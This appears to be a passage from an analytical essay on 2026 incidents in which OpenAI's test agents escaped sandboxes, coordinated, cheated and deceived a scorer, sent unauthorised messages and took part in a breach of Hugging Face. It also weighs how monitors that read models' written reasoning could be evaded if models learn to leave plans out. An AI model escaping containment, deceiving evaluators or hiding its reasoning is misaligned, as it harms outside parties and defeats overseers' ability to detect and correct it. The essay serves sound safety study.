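METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. In a batch of 30,000, an escape rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean nine escapes. To be 95% confident that the chance of even one escape from such a batch is below 1%, the testers would need about nine million runs without an escape.

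The calculation also assumes that the agents act independently and that the real run resembles the test. In July, one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others. An agent with an impossible task and a lot of time may also look for weaknesses it would never have found in a short test.

The claim that a model wouldn't try to do harm needs evidence of how the model behaves when it has a real opportunity. OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the same instructions and software as its customers' models. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven agents joining an attack if 700 would otherwise have done so.

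Developers can also look for milder forms of the same behaviour. The cheating and the unauthorised messages in OpenAI's training runs were visible in the models' written reasoning long before July. In a safety case, a developer could commit to stopping a run when such signs pass a set level, and OpenAI says it is introducing thresholds of this kind. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitors would catch something new.

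This evidence also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend to do. OpenAI's agents openly described their attempts to deceive the scorer. If training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, a model could learn to leave such plans out. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding or penalising reasoning, but discovered in the spring that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

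None of these methods removes the difficulty that Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". By deliberately training a model badly, Anthropic showed that developers can produce dangerous behaviour in simulation and study it there. But Anthropic based parts of those simulations on incidents that had already happened.

### Whether anyone had to be harmed

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", and it made most of its changes only after another company had been harmed. One of the outside investigators adds, in a post on Planned Obsolescence, that this warning "might be the last one we get". On this reading, developers are learning by trial, and the incidents are the harm that results. Nobody had planned for hundreds of agents to organise themselves, so no test checked for it, and developers found out when it happened. The harm could be much greater with more capable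 systems.

The other reading is that the sandboxes were poor and that developers can build better ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI failed to act on. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. An open internet connection, a monitor that isn't running and an alert that nobody passes on are ordinary failures that developers can fix by ordinary means.

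The second reading has more support in the case of the July attack. By July 5 OpenAI had evidence that its agents were communicating, reaching the internet and taking over internal systems. If it had stopped the evaluations then, it could have learned most of what it now knows without the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI still learned from its agents' mistakes, which fits the Upstate Weekly News essay, but it could repair most of the mistakes it learned from.

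Better sandboxes don't correct what training has taught a model, and they can fail again. OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening its systems when the agent got through to the chatbot in September. That mistake was much smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI stopped work because of it. This could mean oversight was improving, or that the next gap will also be discovered only when an agent uses it.

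OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that the company's most capable models now get no live internet access during training. Each model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before its public release. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment once the model has wider access. A model trained entirely offline may therefore first get live internet access when employees start using it, so its developers will have to judge beforehand whether the caution it learned offline will carry over.
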